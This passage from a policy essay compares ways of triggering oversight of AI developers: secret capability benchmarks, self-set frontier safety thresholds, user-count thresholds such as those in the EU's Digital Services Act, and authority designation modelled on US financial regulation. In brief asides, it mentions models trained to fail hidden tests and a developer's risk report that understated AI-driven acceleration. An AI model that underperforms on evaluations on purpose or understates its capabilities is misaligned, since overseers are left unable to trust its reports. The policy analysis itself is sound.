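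These critics are right about June. A company that watched the government force a competitor's product offline would think hard before refusing a request. But the episode is weaker evidence about the capability trigger than it seems, because the Commerce Department acted under export control law, not the order, and both interventions came weeks before the August deadline for the benchmark and the framework. They show that the administration was willing to hold back models without a settled test. Outsiders cannot judge whether the framework has since replaced that improvisation with something more predictable. The clearest evidence would be a developer that declined the review of a covered model, released it anyway and suffered no consequences.

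The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and suspects that another administration might have done much the same with Mythos. But it wants Congress to attach conditions to that power, including mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Several bills before Congress would give federal testing a statutory basis.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

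There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, severely criticises the order but grants that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. If the tasks were published, a developer could also train its model on them, or train it to fail them, and in either case the score would no longer reflect the model's real ability.

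The burden falls on those who have to plan around a threshold they cannot see. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet it, and that the public will have no opportunity to comment on the criteria, as it normally would with a federal standard. In Kaplow's terms, the benchmark may be a rule for the NSA, but it works like a standard for a developer without security clearance. A developer's right to ask about a model still in development helps if the answer is useful, but it does not help academics, journalists or smaller rivals find out whether the NSA treats companies alike. Hickok notes that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

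Much of this secrecy isn't needed to protect the test. A driving examiner doesn't announce the route, but anyone can read what a driver must be able to do to pass. The government could likewise classify the tasks but publish the skills it tests for, the number of models it has covered and a way to appeal. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the largest companies, which have been briefed on the framework.

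The administration seems to be moving in the opposite direction. Within weeks of the order, reports emerged that it had told CAISI to stop publishing the results of its model evaluations, which prompted the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). CAISI had been the closest thing to a public check on the government's view of a model. If it stops publishing its results, outsiders will have little to compare with what companies report about themselves.

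### When the developer sets the threshold

Those company reports matter more because the administration has chosen to rely on self-regulation. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's new term for AI). Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to monitor those models' capabilities, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check the controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures. The accord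 has no trigger in the sense used here, since it covers whoever signed it.

Leading developers already had capability triggers. Under a frontier safety policy, a company describes a dangerous ability, tests its models for it and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. The steps are the same as for a government test, except that the company takes all of them itself. One advantage is that a developer can test during training as well as before and after release, whereas the federal review apparently waits until a model is almost ready to launch.

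On November 10, 2026, in an amendment to the S-1 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold in its own policy for AI-accelerated progress, meaning that AI speeds up the development of better AI. Capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for them. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes such a speed-up or expects one. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

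Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. In a separate review that month, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

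The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and a company can accept that figure and still doubt that its current models have crossed a threshold for progress as a whole. But METR described a speed-up that had already happened, while Anthropic cited one that it expected. Anthropic reached its conclusion about three months after a report that METR thought had understated the acceleration. The company need not have acted in bad faith. When a company writes the threshold, collects the data and decides what counts as crossing it, an honest mistake in its own favour can last until someone else sees the data.

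The date of that decision matters a great deal. In October METR had reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because of the company's safeguards. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities becomes less reliable as capabilities grow, and this happens sooner if they are growing twice as fast.

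Capability tests come late, so it is sensible to count expected progress and begin safeguards before the dangerous model exists. This would be harder to write into law, because nobody can check a forecast of what future models will do in the way that anyone with the plans for a training run can check a forecast of its compute. A company could delay the safeguards by slightly lowering its estimate of its own progress, and a regulator would struggle to prove the estimate wrong. A law that used capability forecasts would at least need to give an outside evaluator the same data as the company and let the evaluator publish its own estimate.

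Anthropic has gone some way towards this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. Even so, it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed-up, saying that publication could help other developers accelerate too. The government classified its cyber benchmark for a similar reason, and Anthropic's may be just as valid. But METR had read the evidence before Anthropic removed it, and could publish a conclusion that the company had not yet reached. Executive Order 14409 gives no outside evaluator a comparable role.

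## The case for reach: audiences and user numbers

Reach is the number of people a service serves or could serve. For many consumer harms, it determines how much damage a fault does. Counting users also avoids most of the arguments about access, because outsiders can estimate how many people use a chatbot without seeing its weights or test results, and companies often announce the figure.

Suppose a chatbot gives one user in a million dangerously wrong medical advice each month. That is one person a month if it has 1 million users and 150 people if it has 150 million. An audit that halves the error rate might cost about the same at either company, but it would spare 75 people a month at the larger company and one person every two months at the smaller. If oversight has a fixed cost per company, lawmakers get the most from it by starting with the services that have the most users.

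Size also makes failures happen together. Imagine that 100 million people take advice from chatbots and that each chatbot has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. On average the flaws affect 1 million people, whether everyone uses the same chatbot or the users are spread evenly over a hundred. But with a single chatbot there is a 1% chance that all 100 million get the same bad advice, while a hundred independent chatbots would almost never all fail at once. The same reasoning applies to political influence and to dependence, since an outage at a service that everybody uses leaves people without an alternative. Broadcasting regulators have worried about influence for most of a century and have found it hard to define what counts as an audience.

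### The American cap and the UHF discount

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits the share of the country's television households that one owner's stations may reach. Congress fixed the limit at 39% in 2004. The FCC treats a station as reaching every television household in its local market, including those that never watch it, so the cap measures potential audience.

It does not count every station in full. In 1985 the FCC decided that a station broadcasting on ultra-high frequency (UHF, channels 14 and up) would count for only half the households in its market. There was a sound technical reason. Analogue UHF signals faded faster than the very-high-frequency (VHF) signals of channels 2 to 13, so UHF stations really did reach fewer homes. The calculation is

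counted reach = households in VHF markets + ½ × households in UHF markets

and an owner with both kinds of station in one market counts that market once, in full. An owner could therefore comply with the cap like this:

| Stations | Share of US households in their markets | Share counted |
|---|---|---|
| VHF | 9% | 9% |
| UHF | 60% | 30% |
| Total | 69% | 39% |

An owner with only UHF stations could reach 78% of households, twice the number in the law.

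American full-power stations finished switching to digital broadcasting in June 2009, which removed the technical reason for the UHF discount. Digital signals travel at least as well on UHF as on VHF, and many stations moved to UHF by choice. The FCC abolished the discount in 2016, but a new majority restored it the next year. That majority accepted that UHF stations were no longer weaker, but argued that ending the discount tightened the cap, which the agency should not do without reviewing the cap itself. So for most of two decades the legal cap was 39%, while the counting rule allowed far more. In August 2025 the broadcaster Nexstar agreed to buy its rival Tegna. Nexstar asked for a waiver because the combined group would have exceeded the cap even with the discount.

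The FCC voted 2–1 on August 6, 2026, to repeal the cap, with the Republican majority arguing that the change would help local stations survive, according to Law360's *FCC Lifts 39% Broadcast Ownership Cap In Controversial Vote*. The final rule (Federal Register, 2026) takes effect on January 11, 2027, and removes the paragraph that contains both the cap and the discount. From then on, the FCC will review each large merger for its effects on competition, local service and diversity of viewpoint, which in Kaplow's terms replaces a rule with a standard.

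It is unclear whether the repeal will survive. Opponents argue that only Congress can raise the limit, as Law360's *FCC To Vote On Scrapping 39% Nat'l Broadcast Audience Cap* reported before the vote. The FCC replies that Congress told it in 2004 to "modify its rules", and that the power to modify a rule includes the power to change it again.

### Germany counts viewing

German law uses a measure closer to actual influence. Under the Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among Germany's sixteen states, a company is presumed to have dominant power over public opinion if its channels attract 30% of all television viewing, averaged over a year. The presumption can also apply at 25% if the company is dominant in a related media market, or if its television and other media together give it as much influence as a 30% viewing share would. A company with dominant power may not acquire more channels,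 and it may have to sell some or give airtime to independent producers.

This test can give a very different result from the American one, since a channel that every household can receive but hardly anyone watches has a reach of 100% and an audience share close to zero. The German test also counts influence in other media. Television viewing can be measured quite precisely, but there is no agreed rate for converting newspaper readers into television viewers. When the newspaper publisher Axel Springer tried to buy the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1, whose channels had about 22% of viewing, the commission on media concentration converted the influence of Springer's newspapers and other media into an equivalent television audience. This brought the total to about 42%, and the commission blocked the deal in January 2006. Germany's Federal Administrative Court found the refusal unlawful in 2014, eight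 years after Springer had dropped the bid.

An AI law based on reach would have to choose between counting users and measuring a system's share of total use. A monthly user count gives equal weight to someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe and someone who talks to it for three hours every night. Hours of use matter more for emotional dependence, and a share of total use would reflect them better. But calculating a share requires defining the market, which is difficult because chatbots compete with search engines, tutors and friends.

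### The EU's 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines, places its heaviest duties on services that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. These services must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. They must also pay for an independent audit and give researchers access to data. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, puts the maximum fine for a breach at 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

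Each service counts its own users and publishes the average at least every six months, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, and the European Commission uses the figure to decide whether to designate the service. Designation is close to automatic, and a company cannot avoid it by showing that its service is safe. However, the Commission can reject a company's figure. Its list of designated services includes the pornography site Pornhub with "above 45" million users, a figure the Commission determined itself.

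User numbers depend heavily on how a user is defined. In the same list, LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users, just over the 45 million threshold, and 132.5 million visits by people who were not logged in. The threshold applies to a six-month average, so a new service with no users for four months and 120 million in each of the next two would average 40 million and stay below the threshold while it was growing fastest. A service can also lose its designation. In May 2025 the Commission withdrew its designation of Stripchat, a pornography site that had fallen below 45 million users, and the extra duties ended four months later.

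Zalando, a German online fashion shop, challenged the Commission's count of its users in court. It sells its own stock and also lets other sellers trade on its site, and only the second activity makes it a platform under the DSA. The Commission counted all of the site's more than 83 million monthly users, while Zalando put the relevant figure at around 30 million, based on the value of the other sellers' sales. The EU's General Court sided with the Commission in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), the Commission could treat all visitors as having seen other sellers' products because Zalando could not tell which of them had. Some product pages looked identical whoever was selling, and shoppers learned the seller's name only after choosing a size.

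The ruling counts uncertainty against the company that holds the data, which gives companies a reason to measure properly. Zalando now reports two figures, 74.5 million for its own retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content. The second is well below the threshold, but Zalando is still on the list. It has appealed, and complains that without a common method the law applies inconsistently. The complaint has some merit, because the DSA lets the Commission set a counting method in secondary legislation, as Euronews (2025) noted, and the Commission had not done so when the court ruled.

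Amazon, with 181.3 million users, could not plausibly dispute its count, so it challenged the threshold. Both companies also argued that a shop does not pose the same risks as a social network. The General Court dismissed Amazon's case in November 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *DSA* (2025), the General Court held that a threshold based on user numbers was "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate", because a platform with more than 45 million users may expose a great many people to illegal content. The court gave the legislature wide discretion, so its judgment establishes that a user threshold is lawful but is much weaker evidence that this one identifies the riskiest services. Amazon has appealed as well, and Peers listed both appeals as pending in October 2026.

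### How ChatGPT came to be designated

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Its user figures had been public for some time. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported that ChatGPT's search feature had 11.2 million monthly users in the EU in October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025. In October 2025 OpenAI published a figure of 120.4 million, and Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* still called designation hypothetical. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) put the count at about 159 million in April 2026, when the Commission was still assessing the service's status. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives its latest average, for the six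 months to September 2026, as 185.6 million. That is around 41% of the EU's population.

The Commission therefore took about ten months to act on a user figure that was already more than twice the threshold. The extra duties apply only from January 2027, because the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the newly designated services four months to comply. Although counting ChatGPT's users was easy, classifying the service was hard, because the DSA's heavier duties cover only platforms and search engines and its drafters did not have anything like ChatGPT in mind.

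Euronews reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can respond to queries by searching the web. Stan points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) that platform law shields companies from liability for what their users post, so calling a chatbot a platform would have implied that its answers were somebody else's content.

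The search-engine label may also leave some uses of ChatGPT uncovered. All of OpenAI's published figures cover search alone, and many conversations with ChatGPT involve no search. In Stan's example, a request to name the local candidates in an election should now fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. A member of the European Parliament complained that emotional dependency and manipulative design escape the strictest duties. These are among the harms for which a user-based trigger makes most sense, but the trigger may miss them because the definition of a search engine doesn't depend on how many people are at risk.

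The gap may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could qualify as one. Even if it doesn't, they argue, an assessment of search has to examine how the model selects, ranks and cites its sources. Outside researchers will be able to request data to check the assessment. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using that right to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. This oversight suits harms that come from reach, because they appear in the effects on millions of people and no test of the model before release would reveal them.

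### User numbers combined with functions in Britain

The UK's Online Safety Act tries to be more selective by combining user numbers with a service's features. Regulations in force since February 2025 set two routes into Category 1, the group of services with the heaviest duties. A service qualifies if it has more than 34 million monthly UK users, about half the population, and a system that recommends content. It also qualifies with more than 7 million users if it has such a system and lets users forward or share one another's posts. A search engine needs more than 7 million users to enter a separate category with lighter duties.

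The idea is that reach does more damage when software recommends content to people and they can share it. A service with 10 million users but no means of sharing stays out of Category 1, which is right if the concern is content going viral. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, feared that the functions were broad enough to put the encyclopedia in Category 1. Wikipedia would then have to offer identity checks, although its volunteers often write under pseudonyms for their own safety. The High Court dismissed the Foundation's challenge in August 2025, but the judge warned that the ruling was no licence to impose duties that would significantly impede Wikipedia's work. The DSA covers Wikipedia solely because of its 151.1 million users.

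### User thresholds in AI law

Several AI laws include user thresholds, mostly far lower ones that trigger lighter duties. California's AI Transparency Act applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that has more than 1 million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in the state. The producer must offer a free tool for detecting images, video and audio that its system made, and must embed hidden marks in that material. The legislature passed the act in 2024 and later postponed its start from January 1 to August 2, 2026. Read literally, the definition does not require the million users to be in California, so a Japanese image generator with a few Californian visitors could be covered.

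Under the decree that implements South Korea's AI Basic Act, a foreign provider without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if it averaged at least 1 million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year, or if it meets one of the revenue tests. A million users a day is a much harder test to meet than a million a month, because most users of an app don't open it daily. The duty is light, but it gives the regulator someone to contact and, if necessary, fine. Reach is a sensible trigger here because a foreign company's effect on Korea depends on how many Koreans use its service, wherever it trained the model.

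China's 2023 measures on generative AI set no user threshold. They require any public service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to complete a security assessment and file details about its algorithm. Under rules from 2018, the phrase covers services such as forums, chat rooms and live streaming, and a service needs a new assessment when its user numbers grow markedly. The test is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and a broad one, since almost any chatbot open to the public can influence opinion. The breadth is deliberate and reflects the government's interest in political control as much as safety. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, proposed adding user thresholds for AI services that imitate a human personality, which would need a security assessment once they had 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active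 users.

| Law | User threshold | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million a month, averaged over six months | Risk assessment, audit, data access for researchers |
| UK Online Safety Act | 34 million a month, or 7 million, each with specified functions | Category 1 duties |
| California AI Transparency Act | Over 1 million a month | Detection tool and marking of AI-made media |
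| South Korea's AI Basic Act (foreign providers) | 1 million a day | Local representative |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI | 1 million registered or 100,000 a month | Security assessment |

The Chinese draft has the lowest monthly threshold, 1/450 of the DSA's, although China has about three times as many people as the EU. That makes sense if the authorities think a companion chatbot does more harm per user than a search engine. Any user threshold reflects a guess about how dangerous the service is to each user.

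### Which harms grow with the number of users

Total harm is the number of users multiplied by the average harm to each, and a user count measures only the first. A companion app with 500,000 users that seriously harms one in 5,000 each month injures 100 people a month. A general chatbot with 50 million users that seriously harms one in a million each month injures 50. Only the chatbot would cross a threshold of 45 million users. User numbers are a good guide to total harm when services are similar enough that harm per user varies little, as with rival general-purpose chatbots, but a poor one across different kinds of product.

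With that condition, reach works well for misinformation, biased answers, privacy breaches and the effects of advertising, and even better for influence on elections. If a chatbot could shift the votes of 2% of its users, always in the same direction, it would move 0.1% of the vote when 5% of voters used it and 0.8% when 40% did. Margins of that size decide close elections. A small service with the same bias would rarely change a result, so the case for leaving small services alone is strong here.

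The number of users matters little for catastrophic misuse, because one person with a sufficiently capable model could do enormous damage. More users bring more potential attackers, but attackers choose their tools, and they may well prefer an obscure service with weak safeguards to a popular one that monitors its customers. A user count would have ranked Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most worrying models of 2026, among the least important, because Anthropic held it back from general release. A user count also misses any harm a model does before release, when it has no public users.

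Some of a model's reach is also invisible to the company that trained it. Nobody counts the people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. A developer that sells access to other businesses may know how many customers it has but not how many people use their products. A single model could serve 100 million people through fifty apps, none of which comes near 45 million users. Under a law that counts each service's users separately, a fault in that model could affect as many people as a fault in ChatGPT without any of the apps reaching the threshold. The EU's AI Act partly allows for this by also considering how many registered business users a model has.

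## The case for designation by an authority

Designation lets an authority weigh whatever evidence it has about a particular company. Triggers based on compute, test scores or user numbers require lawmakers to decide in advance which number will indicate danger. The case for designation is strongest where the authority has to exercise judgment, because lawmakers cannot write a formula that covers every way a company might become dangerous.

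The near-collapse of American International Group (AIG) in 2008 is a good example. AIG was an insurer, so the rules for large banks did not apply to it. Much of its loss came from a unit of a few hundred people that had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. The US government committed about $182 billion to the rescue, largely because AIG's failure would have hurt the banks that had bought the swaps. Lawmakers had set no threshold for swaps sold by insurers because few people had seen them as a threat to the whole financial system. An authority with the power to designate any financial company for oversight would still have had to notice the problem, but it would not have needed a new law to act.

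AI laws could have the same kind of gap. Suppose a company trains no models but connects other developers' models to laboratory equipment for a dozen customers. It would be far below any compute or user threshold, but an authority could designate it based on incident reports or warnings from its employees.

### How the United States names a risky financial company

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and most of its ten voting members head federal financial regulators. The Council can designate a financial company that is not a bank, such as an insurer, for supervision by the Federal Reserve. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. For banks, which Congress understood better, the act automatically applied stricter rules to any with at least $50 billion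 in assets. Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion in 2018.

The Council can designate a company if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the financial stability of the United States, or if the nature, size or mix of its activities could do so even without distress. The act lists ten factors to consider, including how much the company has borrowed, how closely it is tied to other large firms and how far other agencies already regulate it. The act does not weight the factors, and the Council may add others.

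In 2012 the Council published guidance that divided the work into three stages. It first used a formula to select companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also exceeded one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. It then studied those companies using public information and other regulators' files. It did not tell a company that it was under review, or invite it to respond, until the third stage.

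The Council has designated four companies this way, and none of them is still designated.

| Company | Designated | Released | Reason for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after the company more than halved its assets |
| Prudential Financial, an insurer | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
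| MetLife, an insurer | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court order |

### Why MetLife won

MetLife was the only one of the four to defeat its designation in court, in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016). According to the opinion, the Council told MetLife in July 2013 that it had reached the third stage. Over the following year the two sides met 12 times, and MetLife eventually submitted more than 21,000 pages. The Council proposed a designation in September 2014, held a hearing in November and voted 9–1 for designation on December 18. The Federal Reserve had not yet written the specific standards MetLife would have to meet.

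MetLife sued, and Judge Rosemary Collyer had to decide whether the Council had been "arbitrary and capricious", a test that usually favors the government. *MetLife v FSOC AMICUS Brief of 15 LawProfs* (2015) argued that Congress had meant the review to be highly deferential and that the designation easily passed. Collyer accepted that the test was deferential but found that the Council had failed it.

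Her first objection was that the Council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. The guidance used six categories of evidence. Three, including size, showed how much damage a company's distress would do, and the other three, including borrowing, showed how vulnerable the company was to distress. When the Council designated MetLife, it treated all six as evidence of damage and declined to assess how likely distress was. An agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons, but the Council insisted that nothing had changed.

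The guidance also defined a threat to stability as one severe enough to cause significant damage to the broader economy. Collyer found that the Council had added up other firms' exposure to MetLife without estimating what they would lose. If a bank lends $100 against collateral worth $95, its exposure is $100 but its direct loss may be only $5. MetLife had asked the Council to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral. The Council refused, arguing that a rush to sell the collateral would push down prices and spread the damage to other firms. This was a fair point, but the Council did not estimate that damage either.

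Collyer's other main objection was that the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, which the company put in the billions of dollars. She relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that had faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for ignoring cost.

A cost test sounds modest, but it depends on the number that is hardest to know:

yearly benefit = chance of distress in a year × damage × share of the damage that supervision prevents

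Suppose that MetLife's failure would cost the economy $1 trillion and that supervision would prevent half of that loss. Supervision is then worth $5 billion a year if the annual chance of distress is 1%, and $500 million if it is 0.1%. If supervision costs $1 billion a year, designation passes a cost-benefit test only in the first case, but nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% one. AIG had a double-A credit rating until the day before its rescue, so an estimate based on its rating would have put the chance very low. An AI authority would have even less evidence, since no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe from which to estimate the odds.

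The Council appealed, but in January 2018, under a new administration, it and MetLife agreed to drop the case, so no higher court ruled on Collyer's reasoning. Much of that reasoning relied on promises the Council had made in its guidance, so the Council might have kept its designation if it had promised less.

### What GE Capital's retreat shows

GE Capital got its designation removed by changing its business. In 2013 it was the largest issuer of commercial paper in the United States, with $43 billion outstanding. Commercial paper is short-term debt that a company must keep replacing. Money market funds, where people keep savings they expect to be safe, held a lot of it. The Council feared that if GE Capital failed to pay, savers would rush to withdraw from those funds and other borrowers would lose their financing too.

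Three years later the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) found that GE Capital had become much less important to the financial system. It no longer owned a US deposit-taking bank or lent to US consumers and small businesses. Mondaq's *FSOC rescinds systemically important designation of GE Capital* reports that the company had disposed of roughly $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86%.

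Officials have drawn opposite lessons from this. In U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016), Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew called designation "a two-way process", in which a company that stops being a threat loses the label. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in a statement reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC’s Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (2025) that GE sold its finance business specifically to escape the burdens of designation, and that companies see designation as a threat to their existence.

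Both can be right about the motive, but whether GE Capital was gaming the trigger depends on whether it became safer. The best evidence that it did is its new funding, because relying much less on short-term debt made it less exposed to a run. The sales are weaker evidence. The buyers included Wells Fargo, a closely supervised bank, but also Blackstone, an investment firm that the Council had never designated, and the Federal Reserve could no longer monitor the loans Blackstone bought. An AI developer could similarly move its most dangerous model out of oversight by selling it to a company that no authority had designated.

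It is also unclear how much designation contributed to the change. GE linked the change to an April 2015 plan to concentrate on industry, according to ABL Advisor's *GE Capital receives approval for rescission of SIFI status*. The Federal Reserve did at least encourage the plan by postponing some of GE Capital's new requirements until 2018. The Bipartisan Policy Center described this as a kind of "suspended designation".

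Prudential's release is harder to defend as a success. Its assets grew from about $709 billion at the end of 2012 to about $832 billion at the end of 2017, but the Council still released it in 2018. By then a new president had appointed most of the members, and they judged the risk from the company to be lower than their predecessors had.

### Guidance that changes with the president

The Council has rewritten its guidance under almost every new president. In 2019, under President Trump, it decided to deal with risky activities across the industry first and to designate individual companies only as a last resort. It also promised to weigh costs against benefits and to estimate how likely a company was to get into trouble. In 2023, under President Biden, it dropped all of these commitments.

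In March 2026 the Council proposed to bring them back. Under the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), the Council would also count only threats of "severe damage" to the economy, a higher bar than in 2023, and would tell a company under review how it could avoid designation. In *Back to the Future* (2026), Debevoise expects the changes to lengthen and narrow the path to designation. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, objects in *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) that they would weaken the Council's power over insurers, mortgage lenders and private equity firms. The Council was still working on the final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026).

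The differences between these documents have mattered less than one might expect. The Council designated no companies under either the 2019 guidance or the 2023 guidance, although the 2023 version made designation easier. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of federal inspectors general, found that the committee responsible for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council explained that it had not selected any company to discuss, and the inspectors accepted that other committees were watching for risks.

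The Council may have gone twelve years without a designation because no company deserved one, or because it no longer wanted a legal fight after MetLife. An unused power still has some value if it makes companies more careful, but that effect probably fades once they stop believing anyone will use it.

### A score with room for judgment

International bank regulators rely much less on discretion. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which brings together central banks and supervisors, scores the world's largest banks every year to find those whose failure would do the most damage. The score has five categories with equal weights. In each, a bank's result is its share of the total for all the banks in the sample, in hundredths of a percent. If a bank has €3 trillion of exposures and the whole sample has €100 trillion, its score for size is

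3 ÷ 100 × 10,000 = 300

Some categories average several indicators. The full calculation for an invented bank might look like this:

| Category | What it covers | Share of sample | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 3.0% | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms | 2.4% | 240 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of assets, underwriting and trading | 3.6% | 360 |
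| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | 1.8% | 180 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts in other countries | 2.2% | 220 |

(300 + 240 + 360 + 180 + 220) ÷ 5 = 260

The cut-off is 130, so this bank counts as globally important. It must hold extra capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, and this surcharge rises in bands.

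| Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

With €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the bank needs an extra €15 billion of capital. If it lowered its score to 229, it would need only €10 billion extra, which explains why some banks trim their balance sheets just before the year-end count. Because the duty grows in steps, an error near the cut-off matters far less than it would if the heaviest duties all began at 130.

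Supervisors can override the result, for example by adding a bank that scores below 130, but the Committee reserves this for exceptional cases. A bank can therefore predict its treatment fairly well, which an insurer facing the Council could not. But somebody had to choose the categories and weights in advance. Equal weights are a convention, and no theory shows that cross-border business matters exactly as much as size. Regulators could agree on the categories because they had just watched banks fail, whereas the designers of an AI score would have to rely more on guesswork.

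### Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, puts the burden of proof on the company. It covers "gatekeepers", companies whose services are an important gateway between businesses and their customers and whose position is entrenched. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes all of these tests:

- It had at least €7.5 billion of EU turnover in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year.
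- It offers the same core service, such as a search engine or social network, in at least three EU countries.
- In each of the last three years, that service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

The company must notify the European Commission within two months of meeting the tests, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. In September 2023 the Commission named its first six gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. A company can rebut the presumption, but only with arguments that "manifestly" call it into question. Some companies have succeeded for particular services, including Google for Gmail and Apple for iMessage. The Commission can also investigate and designate a service below the thresholds, as it did with Apple's iPadOS in April 2024.

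ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, challenged its designation, arguing that its market value came mostly from business in China and that TikTok was a newcomer competing with established networks, and so was not entrenched. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in July 2024, eight months after ByteDance filed it. The court reasoned that the company's value reflected its ability to make money from its many European users. It also noted that TikTok had grown to half the size of Facebook and Instagram in a short time and kept its position after rivals launched competing video services. ByteDance then appealed.

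MetLife and ByteDance both claimed that the authority had exaggerated their importance, but the burden of proof differed. The American Council had to prove that MetLife posed a threat, and it lost because it had not estimated the damage. The Commission could presume that ByteDance qualified for designation, so ByteDance had to prove otherwise, and the Commission needed weeks where the Council had needed 17 months. The EU's AI Act shifts the burden in the same way for models above its compute threshold. But the presumption reintroduces a formula, and only the slower investigation can reach a company that the formula misses.

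### Critical suppliers to banks

Financial regulators have recently begun to designate technology companies, which is a closer precedent for AI. Banks rent computing power from a handful of cloud providers, so one failure could disrupt many banks at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets authorities designate suppliers as critical based on how many important institutions depend on them and how hard they would be to replace. The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None of them was primarily an AI model developer.

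Britain has a similar system. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties* describes how the financial regulators recommend a supplier, and the Treasury then consults the supplier and others before deciding on the evidence whether to designate it. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists the first four as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, with oversight starting on July 13, 2026.

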